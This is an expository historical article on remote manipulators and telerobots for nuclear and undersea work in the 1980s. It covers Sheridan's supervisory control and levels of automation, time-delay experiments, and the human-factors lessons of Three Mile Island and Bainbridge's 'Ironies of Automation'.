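# Autonomous machines for dangerous work in the 1980s, and the first arguments about their safety

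## Why dangerous work was given to machines

During the 1980s, research laboratories, armies and electricity companies tried to build machines that needed less human direction to do dangerous work, such as repairing nuclear plants, cleaning up after reactor accidents and driving military vehicles across open country. Their goal was autonomy, a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions from its own sensor data without a human command for each one. Few of the machines that went into dangerous places had much autonomy. Most had a driver who watched a television screen from a safe distance. The early arguments about the safety of automatic systems arose largely from other equipment, including power-station control rooms, factory robots, a radiotherapy machine and a planned missile defence.

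### Hands behind a wall

By the 1980s, people had been using remotely operated tools for dangerous work for about forty years, beginning with radioactive material. Nuclear laboratories of the 1940s kept their most dangerous samples in hot cells, sealed rooms with walls thick enough to stop most of the radiation. The staff stood outside and needed a way to handle the samples. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, the engineer Raymond Goertz and his colleagues built a pair of tongs that copied the movements of a handle on the safe side of the wall. *Master-Slave Manipulator* (Argonne National Laboratory, 1949) describes the device as the first complete one of its type known to exist. Steel tapes joined the handle (the "master") to the tongs (the "slave"), and the operator watched through a shielded window.

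In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, Goertz (1961) explained that an object can move along three directions and turn about three axes, so a general-purpose manipulator needs six independent motions, plus a seventh to grip. Argonne had also built an electric manipulator with a separate switch for each motion. Its operators worked by trial and error, because a person cannot easily translate "turn the jar and tip it" into a sequence of switches. With a master arm, the operator makes the desired movement and the manipulator copies it.

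Goertz cared as much about force as about position. He described manipulation as a series of collisions, since a hand must run into an object before it can move it. He therefore made his manipulators bilateral, so that a push on the slave arm also pushed on the operator's hand. The arm also yielded when it met resistance. This matters for a job like turning a crank, because a rigid arm that strays slightly from the crank's circular path will strain against the metal.

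In tests at the Aerospace Medical Laboratory, remote handling took six to ten times as long as doing the same job by hand. Goertz thought even that was optimistic, because the testers had chosen only jobs that the manipulator could do. He estimated that the switch-operated machine was about ten times slower still.

In 1954 Goertz replaced the tapes with electric motors that still reflected force, and closed-circuit television later replaced the window, so the operator no longer had to stand next to the work. Designers could instead send people in wearing protective clothing, but *A historical perspective of remote operations and robotics in nuclear facilities* (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 1992) attributes most of the later remote hardware to the poor results of that approach. Feldman and Hamel (1984), in *The Advancement of Remote Systems Technology*, compared nuclear fuel processing plants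 that were cleaned so repair crews could enter with plants that were repaired entirely by remote equipment, and judged that the remote plants had the better operating and environmental record. They worked on Oak Ridge's own remote-handling programme, so they were not neutral, and they conceded that the historical evidence had often been open to subjective interpretation.

### Three machines and one valve

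By 1980 engineers could choose between two working types of machine, the teleoperator and the factory robot, and were proposing to combine them in a telerobot. Suppose someone has to close a valve in a contaminated room.

With a teleoperator, a person controls the distant machine continuously. To turn a valve, for example, she finds it on a television screen, moves the master arm until the gripper closes on the handwheel, and turns it. She can feel if the wheel sticks, and if she sees a cable lying across the valve, she can move it aside. The machine needs no knowledge of the room because she supplies all the judgement, but she must give the task her full attention from start to finish.

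A factory robot would do the same job by replaying a recording. Martin and Hamel (1984), in *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments*, explain that a technician teaches the robot its path once, using a push-button control box or leading the arm through the motion, and a computer then replays the commands. Manufacturers built these arms to position accurately at low cost, which made them stiff, whereas a teleoperator's arm is flexible and light enough to transmit force. Stiffness does little harm on a production line, where clamps hold every part in the position the program requires. In the valve room, somebody would first have to record the path, either there or in an exact copy of the room. The robot would then need no operator, as long as nothing had moved. A fallen cable would spoil the job, because without extra sensors the arm would drive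 straight into it.

Engineers call such a room an unstructured environment, meaning that the machine does not have complete information about the room's layout and contents in advance. Most repair work takes place in environments like this.

The telerobot was meant to work there with less steering. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, defines it as a remote machine that carries out tasks using its own sensing and its instructions, under a human supervisor who sets goals and limits and receives reports. He calls this supervisory control. The operator in the example would point to the valve on a screen, order it closed and set a maximum force. The machine would find the wheel, turn it to its stop and report back. If the wheel jammed, she could raise the force limit or finish the job herself with the master arm. She would be free to attend to other things for most of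 the job, but she would depend on the machine's report and need a way to check that the valve was shut. Operator and machine can divide the work in many ways, from full manual control to none, and Sheridan had arranged these on a ten-level scale.

Laboratories had shown simple versions of this by 1980. Sheridan had as much reason as anyone to promote the idea, but he thought engineers understood cooperation between people and computers too poorly to deserve the word "telerobot". Despite the decade's hopes, human operators are still part of the work. In *DOE Robot Perspective*, Chun, Rimando and Hamel (2025) distinguish remote handling from conventional robotics because remote handling always involves a person.

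### The reasons for more autonomy

Engineers gave five main reasons for moving beyond the teleoperator, and only radiation dose concerned the worker's safety directly.

American rules in the mid-1980s limited a nuclear worker to 3 rem in a quarter and 5 rem in a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm; 100 rem make one sievert). *Robots for nuclear power plants*, a mid-1980s article by Moore, reports that some inspections took place in fields of several hundred rads an hour. For gamma rays a rad is roughly a rem, so at 300 rads an hour a worker would reach the quarterly limit in 36 seconds. This is a strong argument for using a machine but a much weaker one for making it autonomous, because the driver of a teleoperator sits behind the same wall as the supervisor of a telerobot and receives no more radiation. Autonomy reduces dose only where it lets machines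 do jobs that people still enter the room to do.

The same safety limits also gave utilities a financial reason to use machines, because they made labour expensive. Utilities split routine jobs among many people, including temporary workers known as "jumpers", each of whom did a small part before reaching the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American safety regulator, valued each man-rem (one rem received by one person) at $1,000 to the utility, and some companies put it as high as $5,000.

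Operator fatigue was mainly a matter of performance too. Feldman and Hamel report that experienced operators at Oak Ridge, using television and force-reflecting arms, took 8.3 times as long as a person working by hand. The ratio rose to 23 when more of the job involved moving the overhead carrier and other equipment, and to 39 for inexperienced operators. Ten minutes of manual work could become more than six hours of steering. Wehe, Lee and colleagues (1989), in *Intelligent Robotics and Remote Systems for the Nuclear Industry*, wanted on-board computers to relieve the operator of this continuous, tedious control. Better arms could also reduce the burden. Martin and Hamel list work as taking 60 to 80 times as long as by hand with a joystick that lacked force feedback, 16 times with one force-reflecting arm and 8 times with a pair, so much of the gain required no autonomy.

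Communication problems make a better case for autonomy. When signals take seconds to arrive, as they do between the Earth and the Moon, an operator has to move a little, wait for the picture and move again. Force feedback makes this worse, because a push that arrives late can destabilise the operator's control. Sheridan describes how experiments in the 1960s showed a way around the delay, in which the person sends a goal and a computer at the far end makes the rapid corrections. Inside a power station the delay is negligible, but concrete and electrical interference can cut a radio link altogether. So the designers of IRIS, a battery-powered inspection vehicle on tracks, planned a very modest form of autonomy, with enough on-board computing for the vehicle to retrace its path if it lost the signal.

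Some decisions also had to be made too quickly for a remote operator, even over a perfect link. A gripper may have to tighten as soon as an object starts to slip, or an arm may have to stop before it hits a pipe. Sheridan and his colleague Ferrell had made this argument for supervisory control in 1967. The argument is more about the success of the task and the safety of the plant than the safety of the operator, who is elsewhere.

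### Cheap computers and expert systems

Microprocessors, which put a computer's processor on a single chip, made these ideas affordable. They had already made the programmable factory robot a practical product in the 1970s. In remote handling, Feldman and Hamel expected microprocessors to keep an arm away from obstacles, help align a tool, point the camera automatically, change tools without human steering and diagnose faults. Each use would relieve the operator of one task, but she would still control the job as a whole.

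The most admired example was Odex, a six-legged walking machine from the American company Odetics. It had a microprocessor for each leg and a seventh to coordinate them, and it could lift more than five times its own weight. The computers worked out how to place the legs, but an operator or a remote computer still decided where it should go. Moore's suggestion that Odex might be close to the fully autonomous robot therefore seems generous, since coordinating legs is a much smaller problem than choosing what to do in a damaged plant.

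Engineers looked to expert systems to choose the machine's actions. An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge, typically as if-then rules, and uses an inference system to work out which rules apply to the facts at hand. A rule for the valve room might be "If the wheel has reached its stop and water is still flowing, then treat the valve as faulty and call the operator." The program can chain many rules together and list the ones it used. It does not need a formula for the whole problem, which made it attractive for maintenance, where much of the skill is rules of thumb.

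Wehe and colleagues wanted to combine such rules with physical models of the plant, so that a robot could compare the effects it observed with those each possible cause would produce. They thought an expert system would almost certainly form the top level of control and would select and order the tasks. They cited a forecast that walking robots under purely artificial control would be mature between 2005 and 2010.

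Their description of existing machines was much more sober. Artificial intelligence played only a small part in the robots the nuclear industry used in 1989, and people were still better at interpreting a scene and making decisions with incomplete information. Surbot, one of the more advanced machines, could learn a path and a set of inspections in a room and later repeat them unaided, much like a factory robot on wheels. Research machines such as Oak Ridge's HERMIES went further, but Wehe and colleagues thought robots needed far more on-board intelligence before they could do routine, general-purpose work in the field. The method itself was also hard to apply to repairs, because specialists can write rules only for situations they foresee, and the Oak Ridge history of 1992 describes typical repair tasks as seldom repetitive, structured or planned.

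### What the utilities hoped to buy

The electricity companies were chiefly interested in keeping their reactors running. Moore, writing for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American utilities, said openly that the economic motive was plant availability and that lower radiation exposure was a by-product. Replacement power for a large reactor cost about $500,000 per idle day. The NRC priced radiation exposure at $1,000 per man-rem, so one idle day cost as much as 500 man-rem, the full annual allowance of a hundred workers.

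Two studies tried to put figures on the benefit. For the NRC, the Remote Technology Corporation looked at inspection tasks such as reading gauges, finding leaks and checking valve positions. It concluded from two existing plants that robots already on the market would reduce both doses and operating costs, though the savings could differ a good deal from plant to plant. For EPRI, the Battelle research institute surveyed 22 maintenance tasks and worked out the economics of three:

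| Task | Expected time to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the reactor cavity | Under one year |
| Unbolting and rebolting flanges | Under one year |
| Radiation surveys | About three years |

With the lowest assumed values for dose and lost days, a robot for bolting would still pay for itself in slightly more than a year, and one for surveys in less than four. Battelle projected a price below $200,000 per robot and a net saving of $100,000 to $1 million. But its researchers concluded that no robot could do any of the three jobs without further development, so these estimates were for machines that were not yet available. The NRC study's conclusions were more confident, partly because inspecting a valve is easier than working on one.

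EPRI's managers did not expect autonomous machines soon. John Taylor, who directed its nuclear division, considered single-purpose devices for cutting, welding and inspecting pipes mature and indispensable, but said that multipurpose robots with some artificial intelligence had "a long way to go". His colleague R. K. Winkleblack wanted to "keep man in the loop" to observe, decide and control, and said that the devices under study were, strictly speaking, remote-controlled equipment. The vehicles then working in the damaged Three Mile Island plant were also remote-controlled.

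The International Atomic Energy Agency reprinted Moore's article in its *Bulletin* in autumn 1985. A box printed with the article described a Japanese classification of robots, from M1, a simple teleoperated arm, to M4, a fully autonomous machine. According to the box, technology at the time had reached M3, in which an operator teaches the robot or a computer controls it numerically, and research was well into M4. Economics would decide how widely the robots were used, according to the same box.

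Michael Kolar, who had worked on EPRI's robot studies since they began in 1981, doubted that sophisticated robots would be widely used soon. He did not know whether crews could train and finish a job quickly enough for the machines to be practical, or what part robots would play in licensing. He did not think the utilities would buy many unless the price fell or a contractor offered the robots as part of a service.

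## Sheridan's theory of human supervision

Keeping a person "in the loop", as EPRI's managers wanted, could mean anything from steering a machine's every movement to sitting beside a stop button while it ran itself. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent much of his career studying the arrangements in between. He described what a supervisor does and how to divide the computing between the operator's end and the machine's. He and his colleague William Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can share a decision.

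The scale came out of research on underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of submersibles and their arms for the US Office of Naval Research in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Offshore oil companies were sending divers to the limits of what the body can stand, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. An unmanned submersible could replace the diver, but its operator saw poorly in murky water and handled objects clumsily. Sheridan's group thought nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for one-off jobs, so they proposed adding modest computer help to a remotely operated vehicle and leaving planning and higher-level decisions to a person.

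### The supervisor's five tasks

Sheridan modeled the supervision of machines on a human manager with a subordinate. Parsons, a human-factors specialist at the Essex Corporation, quotes the version that Sheridan and Hennessy published in 1984, in which the supervisor plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result.

SUPERMAN, a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks built in Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s, illustrates each of these. Suppose the job is to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box.

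The operator first plans the job. Since the nuts may point in any direction but the box never moves, she splits the job into two programs, one for removing a nut and one for putting it in the box.

She then teaches the arm the task by guiding it to the nut with a master arm, pressing a button to record the position, and adding a gripping force, a half turn and a short pull. She also sets a level of resistance to the pull below which the nut counts as free. If the resistance is higher, the nut is still on its thread, so the arm pushes back, lets go and takes another half turn. The program's first command makes all these positions relative to wherever the arm starts, so the same program works on the next nut.

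She monitors the program while it runs, because its test can miss a failure. Jaws that have slipped off the nut also meet little resistance, so if nobody noticed, the program would continue to the box with nothing to deliver.

She can intervene by pulling on the master arm or pressing a stop button. Taking over is awkward because the slave arm has moved under computer control and may no longer match the master's position, so the system has to remove the mismatch before she can steer. Afterwards she can correct the program and save it, which is the learning step.

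Brooks and Sheridan reported in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* that supervisory control improved performance in most of the cases they tested. These were laboratory tasks, and Parsons wanted evidence from working systems before applying the idea more widely. He also thought "supervisory control" was something of a misnomer, since the supervisor does little controlling in real time, and he noticed that descriptions of it paid little attention to maintenance and programming.

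The safety of the arrangement depends most on monitoring. Sheridan listed several reasons why an operator might miss a failure. A component that is not running gives no abnormal reading, an abnormal reading may appear well downstream of the fault, and the operator may have too much to watch. Sheridan wanted computers to compare the measurements with a model of normal behaviour, but he left the final judgement to the operator. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers who distrusted operators still left them whatever tasks the designers could not automate.

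A supervisor can also be confident and wrong. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, separated the two with a measure from information theory. He defined knowledge as the reduction in uncertainty from a state of complete ignorance:

K = log₂ N − Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here N is the number of possible states and pᵢ is the probability that the person gives to each. Four valves that can each be open or shut have 16 possible combinations, so an operator who is sure of the combination has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of knowledge. If she gives one combination a probability of a half and two others a quarter each, she has 2.5 bits. An operator who is sure of the wrong combination also scores 4 bits, so Sheridan added a separate measure, calibration, for how well a belief matches the truth or somebody else's belief. He pointed out that under the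 normal rules of updating, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that a person has set to zero. For example, an operator who has given a stuck valve zero probability will explain away every sign of one.

### One computer at each end

Sheridan's 1984 report also describes the hardware that supervision needs. A "human-interactive" computer with the operator accepts commands in terms she understands, displays what is happening and helps her plan. A "task-interactive" computer at the machine reads the sensors and drives the motors. The link between the two computers is slow or can carry little data, or both.

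The arrangement has two control loops. The machine makes rapid corrections in the fast loop, while the person changes the goal or stops the job through the slow one. For example, a person could not make the rapid corrections for an undersea vehicle without a cable, because it has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second in water. At two kilometres, a command and its reply take at least 2.7 seconds, and the link has too little bandwidth for normal television.

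One station could serve many machines, which Sheridan thought of as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots". The operator's computer might also hold an expert system to advise her. Sheridan said this system was like an organisation's research staff, while the part of the computer that passed on her orders was like its command staff. She could ignore the expert system's advice and still run the machine.

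Giving the orders was harder than the diagram suggests. A telerobot starts with almost no information about which object is which, so the operator may have to touch a valve with the arm or point a laser at it before she can refer to it by name. In his keynote at a workshop at Oak Ridge in December 1988, Sheridan described several ways to teach a movement. The operator could demonstrate or specify every point on the path. She could give a few waypoints, as an air traffic controller does with a pilot, or she could describe the goal and the obstacles and leave the path to the computer. Each method requires a more intelligent machine than the one before. In the keynote, published in *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings* (edited by Parker and Weisbin, 1989), he also insisted that the operator's mental picture of the task, the computer's internal model, the commands and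 the displays must all match one another and the real task.

### Moving and waiting

The best evidence for delegation came from experiments on time delay. William Ferrell, whose doctoral thesis *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964) Sheridan supervised, asked people to do simple tasks that required accuracy, using a manipulator that responded late. The manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Most operators began, without being told, to make a short movement and then wait. They made each movement "open loop", meaning without feedback.

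They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a job would take under delay from tests without any delay. Leaving out small reaction times, the rule is:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

Jobs with finer tolerances need more corrective movements and therefore more waits.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a full master-slave arm from Argonne. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, he ran tape at 7.5 inches a second from the recording head of one video recorder to the playback head of another, 26.25 inches away. White noise in the operators' headphones stopped them from hearing the arm move. The three operators stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a drilled plate over a peg, doing each task at an easy and a difficult scale.

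Move-and-wait worked with this arm too, and completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay added the most time during final positioning, which needed the greatest precision. Black tested only three people, with the arm's force feedback switched off, and he dropped longer jobs, such as joining nuts and bolts, because they tired people out. His result is therefore good evidence only about short tasks that people do by eye.

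The same behaviour appeared much later in remote surgery. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports that people tracing a path began to alternate between moving and pausing when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. They stayed accurate by taking longer, but became less accurate when the experimenters set the pace.

Delegating a job to the machine can reduce the time an operator loses to delay. Suppose she has to fit a cap over a pipe, which takes 20 seconds with no delay. With Black's delay of 3.5 seconds, she makes 12 movements and waits after each, so the job takes 20 + (12 × 3.5) = 62 seconds. If she instead spends 10 seconds specifying the whole job, the machine does it in the same 20 seconds and she waits once for the result, for a total of 10 + 20 + 3.5 = 33.5 seconds.

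| Round-trip delay | Steering each move | Delegating the whole movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 3.5 seconds | 62 seconds | 33.5 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 92 seconds | 36 seconds |

Six seconds is the upper end of Black's figure for a signal between the Earth and the Moon through a relay satellite. With these numbers, delegation saves time once the delay exceeds about 0.9 seconds. Over a short cable in a power station, delegating would waste time unless the operator could reuse the command or do something else while the machine worked.

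The machine does not have to be very reliable for delegation to save time. If a failed attempt uses the full 33.5 seconds and the operator then does the whole job herself, delegation at a 3.5-second delay is still faster on average as long as fewer than about 46% of attempts fail. This calculation assumes that failed attempts do no damage. Where they might, as on a wellhead or a reactor pipe, saving time is a poor reason to delegate.

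Delay also makes the stop button less effective. During a 3.5-second delay, an arm moving at 5 centimetres a second travels another 17.5 centimetres, even if the operator reacts instantly to what she sees. A force limit in the machine's own computer can stop the arm on contact. This is a stronger safety argument for some local autonomy than the time it saves, and the limit needs only a very simple program.

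Besides delegation, Sheridan described another remedy for delay, the predictor display, in which a computer draws a stick figure of the arm over the late television picture to show where the arm should be by now. The operator can see the expected result of a movement at once and avoid several waits. By 1984 researchers had demonstrated the technique for an arm, but not for an arm on a moving vehicle. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, proposed a similar overlay for slow video or sonar pictures, and in his simulations it gave good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible. The prediction is only as accurate as the computer's model, so an object the computer has no information about can still surprise the operator.

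Sheridan suggested keeping some force feedback despite the delay by briefly passing only unexpected or very large forces to the operator, while the system reduced or cut off her control of the arm.

### Ten ways to share a decision

Sheridan and Verplank designed their scale for one elementary decision at a time. All ten levels involve a computer, and even at the first level the computer carries out the human's order.

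| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job when the person hands it over | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and recommends one | Chooses, and can ignore the recommendation |
| 4 | Selects one action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects one action and does it after approval | Approves or refuses |
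| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in good time | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and determines whether to report it | Finds out if the computer reports it |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Has no guaranteed part |

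Later papers often print a slightly different list, in which the computer gives no help at level 1, narrows the options to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4.

For example, an unmanned submersible might be sent to an undersea oil well with a leaking pipe, where its arm can close any of four valves. At level 1 the operator studies the pictures, picks a valve and orders the machine to close it. At level 2 the computer lists the valves that could stop the leak, and at level 3 it also recommends valve B. At level 4 it suggests only valve B, without listing the alternatives, but nothing happens unless the operator acts on the suggestion.

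Between levels 4 and 5, the operator's part changes from choosing to approving. At level 5 the computer has prepared the action as well as selected it, and the arm closes valve B as soon as she agrees. Approving takes less effort than working out her own answer, which makes level 5 attractive but also dangerous, because a busy operator can approve without checking.

Between levels 5 and 6, the operator's role changes from approving an action to vetoing it. The two levels may look alike on a screen, since both show her the proposed action and let her prevent it. But if she does nothing, the valve stays open at level 5 and closes at level 6.

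At level 6 the operator can veto an action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer closes the valve and then reports it. She can order the arm to reopen the valve, but she could not undo a cut cable, so losing the veto matters much more when the action is irreversible. At level 8 she learns what the computer did only if she thinks to ask. At level 9 the computer determines what it reports to her, so a fault in its judgement could also hide the evidence of that fault.

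Time delay can make a level 6 system work like a level 7 system. Suppose the round-trip delay is six seconds and the computer closes the valve ten seconds after sending its warning. The warning takes three seconds to arrive and a veto takes three seconds to return, so the operator has four seconds to read and decide. If the computer waits only five seconds, her veto always arrives too late. The 1978 wording of level 6 called for plenty of time to stop the action, which a later version changed to a restricted time.

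If the link breaks, the leak continues at level 5 until somebody restores contact, whereas at level 6 the machine closes the valve with nobody watching. Level 6 may well be safer for a leak, but most engineers would want the machine to wait if the job were something like cutting a pipe.

In 1988, the 38 participants in a workshop at Oak Ridge, where the national laboratory was building its autonomous HERMIES machines, debated whether humans or machines should have ultimate control. Parker and Weisbin report that opinion leaned towards leaving it with the human in most, if not all, applications of the near future. Some participants thought that stress and overload might justify giving the automated part of a system ultimate control under specified conditions. They cited the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that had shot down an Iranian airliner that July after its crew mistook it for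 a fighter. The incident shows that a human in charge can make a bad decision, but it is weak evidence for putting a computer in charge, since it does not show that a computer would have recognised the airliner. The participants generally agreed that nobody yet knew how to decide when the machine should be the principal controller.

Sheridan thought a robot could not generally be trusted in uncertain surroundings. He also thought the last reason to keep a human operator might be to settle trade-offs between goals that have no common measure, such as speed and avoiding damage. He called the question of who has ultimate control, and when, "a politically tricky issue" that designers would have to settle for each system and mission.

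### Sensing, deciding and acting

Two machines at the same level of automation can differ in how easily the operator can check the computer's judgment. For example, two submersibles might both work at level 5. In the first, the operator watches live video and sees the oil escaping before she approves closing valve B. In the second, the computer selects the camera views, identifies the leak and shows the operator a diagram with valve B marked in red. Both operators can refuse, but the second has little chance of finding out if the computer has mistaken a cloud of silt for oil.

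The scale is no better suited to physical work. A factory robot that replays a recorded path all night with nobody in the room belongs at level 1, because a person made all the decisions before handing over the job. But the robot would count as highly automated if the measure were how long it runs unattended.

Automating lower-level work often does not reduce the person's control, although the ordering also suggests that each gain in automation does. A submersible that automatically holds its depth gives its operator a steady platform, so she can place the arm more exactly than if she also had to steer the vehicle.

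The best-known reply, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In this model, the two submersibles have different profiles because the second has far more automation in the first two functions. The factory robot scores high on action and low on decision.

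The 2000 paper also gives designers a way to choose a level of automation. They should first consider how a proposed level would affect the human, including workload, awareness of the situation, overreliance on the machine and loss of skill. Then they should consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. A designer might therefore automate much of the sensing on a reactor robot but require a person's approval for any cut into a pipe. Designers cannot calculate the right level from the model. Sheridan had already written in 1987 that the choice of what to delegate probably had to be "decided in each new context".

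Some recent scales for AI agents resemble the 1978 list in form more than its revision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It uses a single scale, as the 1978 list did, and does not grade sensing and acting separately. Approval is near the top.

Neither the 1978 scale nor the 2000 model specifies how long a machine may work without its supervisor. In his 1988 keynote, Sheridan called this the "span of autonomy", which he measured loosely in time, distance or number of instructions, and he argued that a telerobot needs different spans for different circumstances. The submersible might run for an hour between routine reports but have to stop and ask as soon as a valve resists more than expected. Emergency messages would take priority over routine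 ones in either direction. A machine at level 7 can do much more before anyone finds out if it works on a wellhead for an hour than if it tightens a gripper for half a second.

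## What automation left for control-room operators to do

Operators at nuclear power stations were already supervisors in Sheridan's sense. Automatic equipment did much of the work while they watched it, adjusted it and stood ready to take over. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island station in Pennsylvania overrode an automatic cooling system that was working correctly, turning a minor fault into the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power.

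### A stuck valve and a misleading light

The station's second unit was a pressurised water reactor. In this type of reactor, pumps push water through the hot core under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and the water then heats a second circuit that makes steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser holds water from the first circuit under a cushion of steam, which controls the pressure. The tank has a relief valve on top.

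At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. The water around the core grew hotter, its pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the turbine stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Fuel continues to give off heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% of full power, so the core still needed cooling. When the pressure fell, the control system cut power to the valve, which should have closed it. The valve stuck open instead, and cooling water began to escape through it.

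The valve's indicator light on the control panel went out. The light showed only whether the valve had power, so this meant that the system had ordered the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. The station had installed the light because the valve had already stuck open once, during start-up tests.

A high-pressure injection system then started automatically and pumped in fresh water at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had a gauge for the water level in the pressuriser but none for the level around the core. They expected a leak to lower both the pressure and the pressuriser level, but the pressure fell while the level rose, because the hole was at the top of the pressuriser. Steam escaped through it, and water from the rest of the circuit moved up to take its place. The gauge therefore showed a full tank while the circuit was emptying. The operators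 had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, since that would remove the steam cushion, so they cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor later testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The alarm printer fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. There were signs of a leak, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve, but that reading was on the back of the control panel. At 4:11 an alarm warned of water collecting in the bottom of the reactor building, but nobody connected it with the valve.

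At about 5:20 the main coolant pumps began to draw in steam, and the crew switched them off. Soon after 6:00 the falling water exposed the top of the core. Someone arriving with the next shift noticed the high temperatures and closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. About 32,000 gallons had escaped in a little over two hours, an average of less than 300 gallons a minute. Full injection would have more than replaced the lost water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in its 1979 report that full injection would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

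### What the inquiry blamed

Other investigators had already named operator error as the fundamental cause of the accident. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on, but it wanted to know why trained people had turned it down. It called the main problems "people-related", a term it applied to the companies and the regulator as well as the crew. The report is not entirely consistent, since its preface describes inappropriate actions by the operators and their supervisors as the major cause.

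The best evidence that others shared the blame with the operators came from the Davis-Besse plant, which had the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the injection system. They were lucky that the reactor was at 9% power and that somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at another utility and an official at the NRC raised similar concerns. Thirteen months after the memorandum, when the accident happened, no new instructions had reached the operators.

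Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the control room, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. One of the station's operators complained about the room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility did nothing.

The President's Commission traced much of this to a way of thinking about accidents. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which happens too fast for people to handle and so has to be left to automatic equipment. They had studied small leaks much less, although these develop slowly and the outcome depends more on the crew. Roger Mattson, who directed systems safety at the NRC, testified that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good". They thought it was cautious to leave his help out of their calculations, but this also left out any harm he might do. A large government study of reactor risk had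 considered human error and small leaks in 1974. According to the President's Commission, the study's figures implied that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains in general terms why operators fail when they have to take over. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works. Designers leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes the operator worse at both.

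Taking over from an automatic system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching may be a beginner again when she takes the controls. If the process then starts to swing, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last correction. She also takes over only when something is wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

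An operator's knowledge of the plant, which includes more than theory, fades too. Some operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on people who had learned their skills under manual control, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

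Watching the process is no easier. She concluded from laboratory studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller may hold the level steady by gradually opening the inlet, so the level will look normal until the inlet is fully open and the leak is already large.

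A more basic difficulty arises when the computer makes better decisions than the operator. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator's judgement is a poor check on the computer's decisions.

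Three Mile Island fits some parts of this argument better than others. The crew struggled because they did not understand the plant well enough to make sense of two gauges that disagreed, and they had only minutes to work out its state. Wandering attention explains little, since they were alert and very busy.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and what it costs to shut down:

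| Situation | Her remedy |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The failure takes a few seconds | Respond automatically, whatever the investment; if that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build the process |
| There is time to act but little time to think | Train the operator on a realistic simulator until the response is routine, and automate any steps she has no time for |
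| The process can be left for several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and act |

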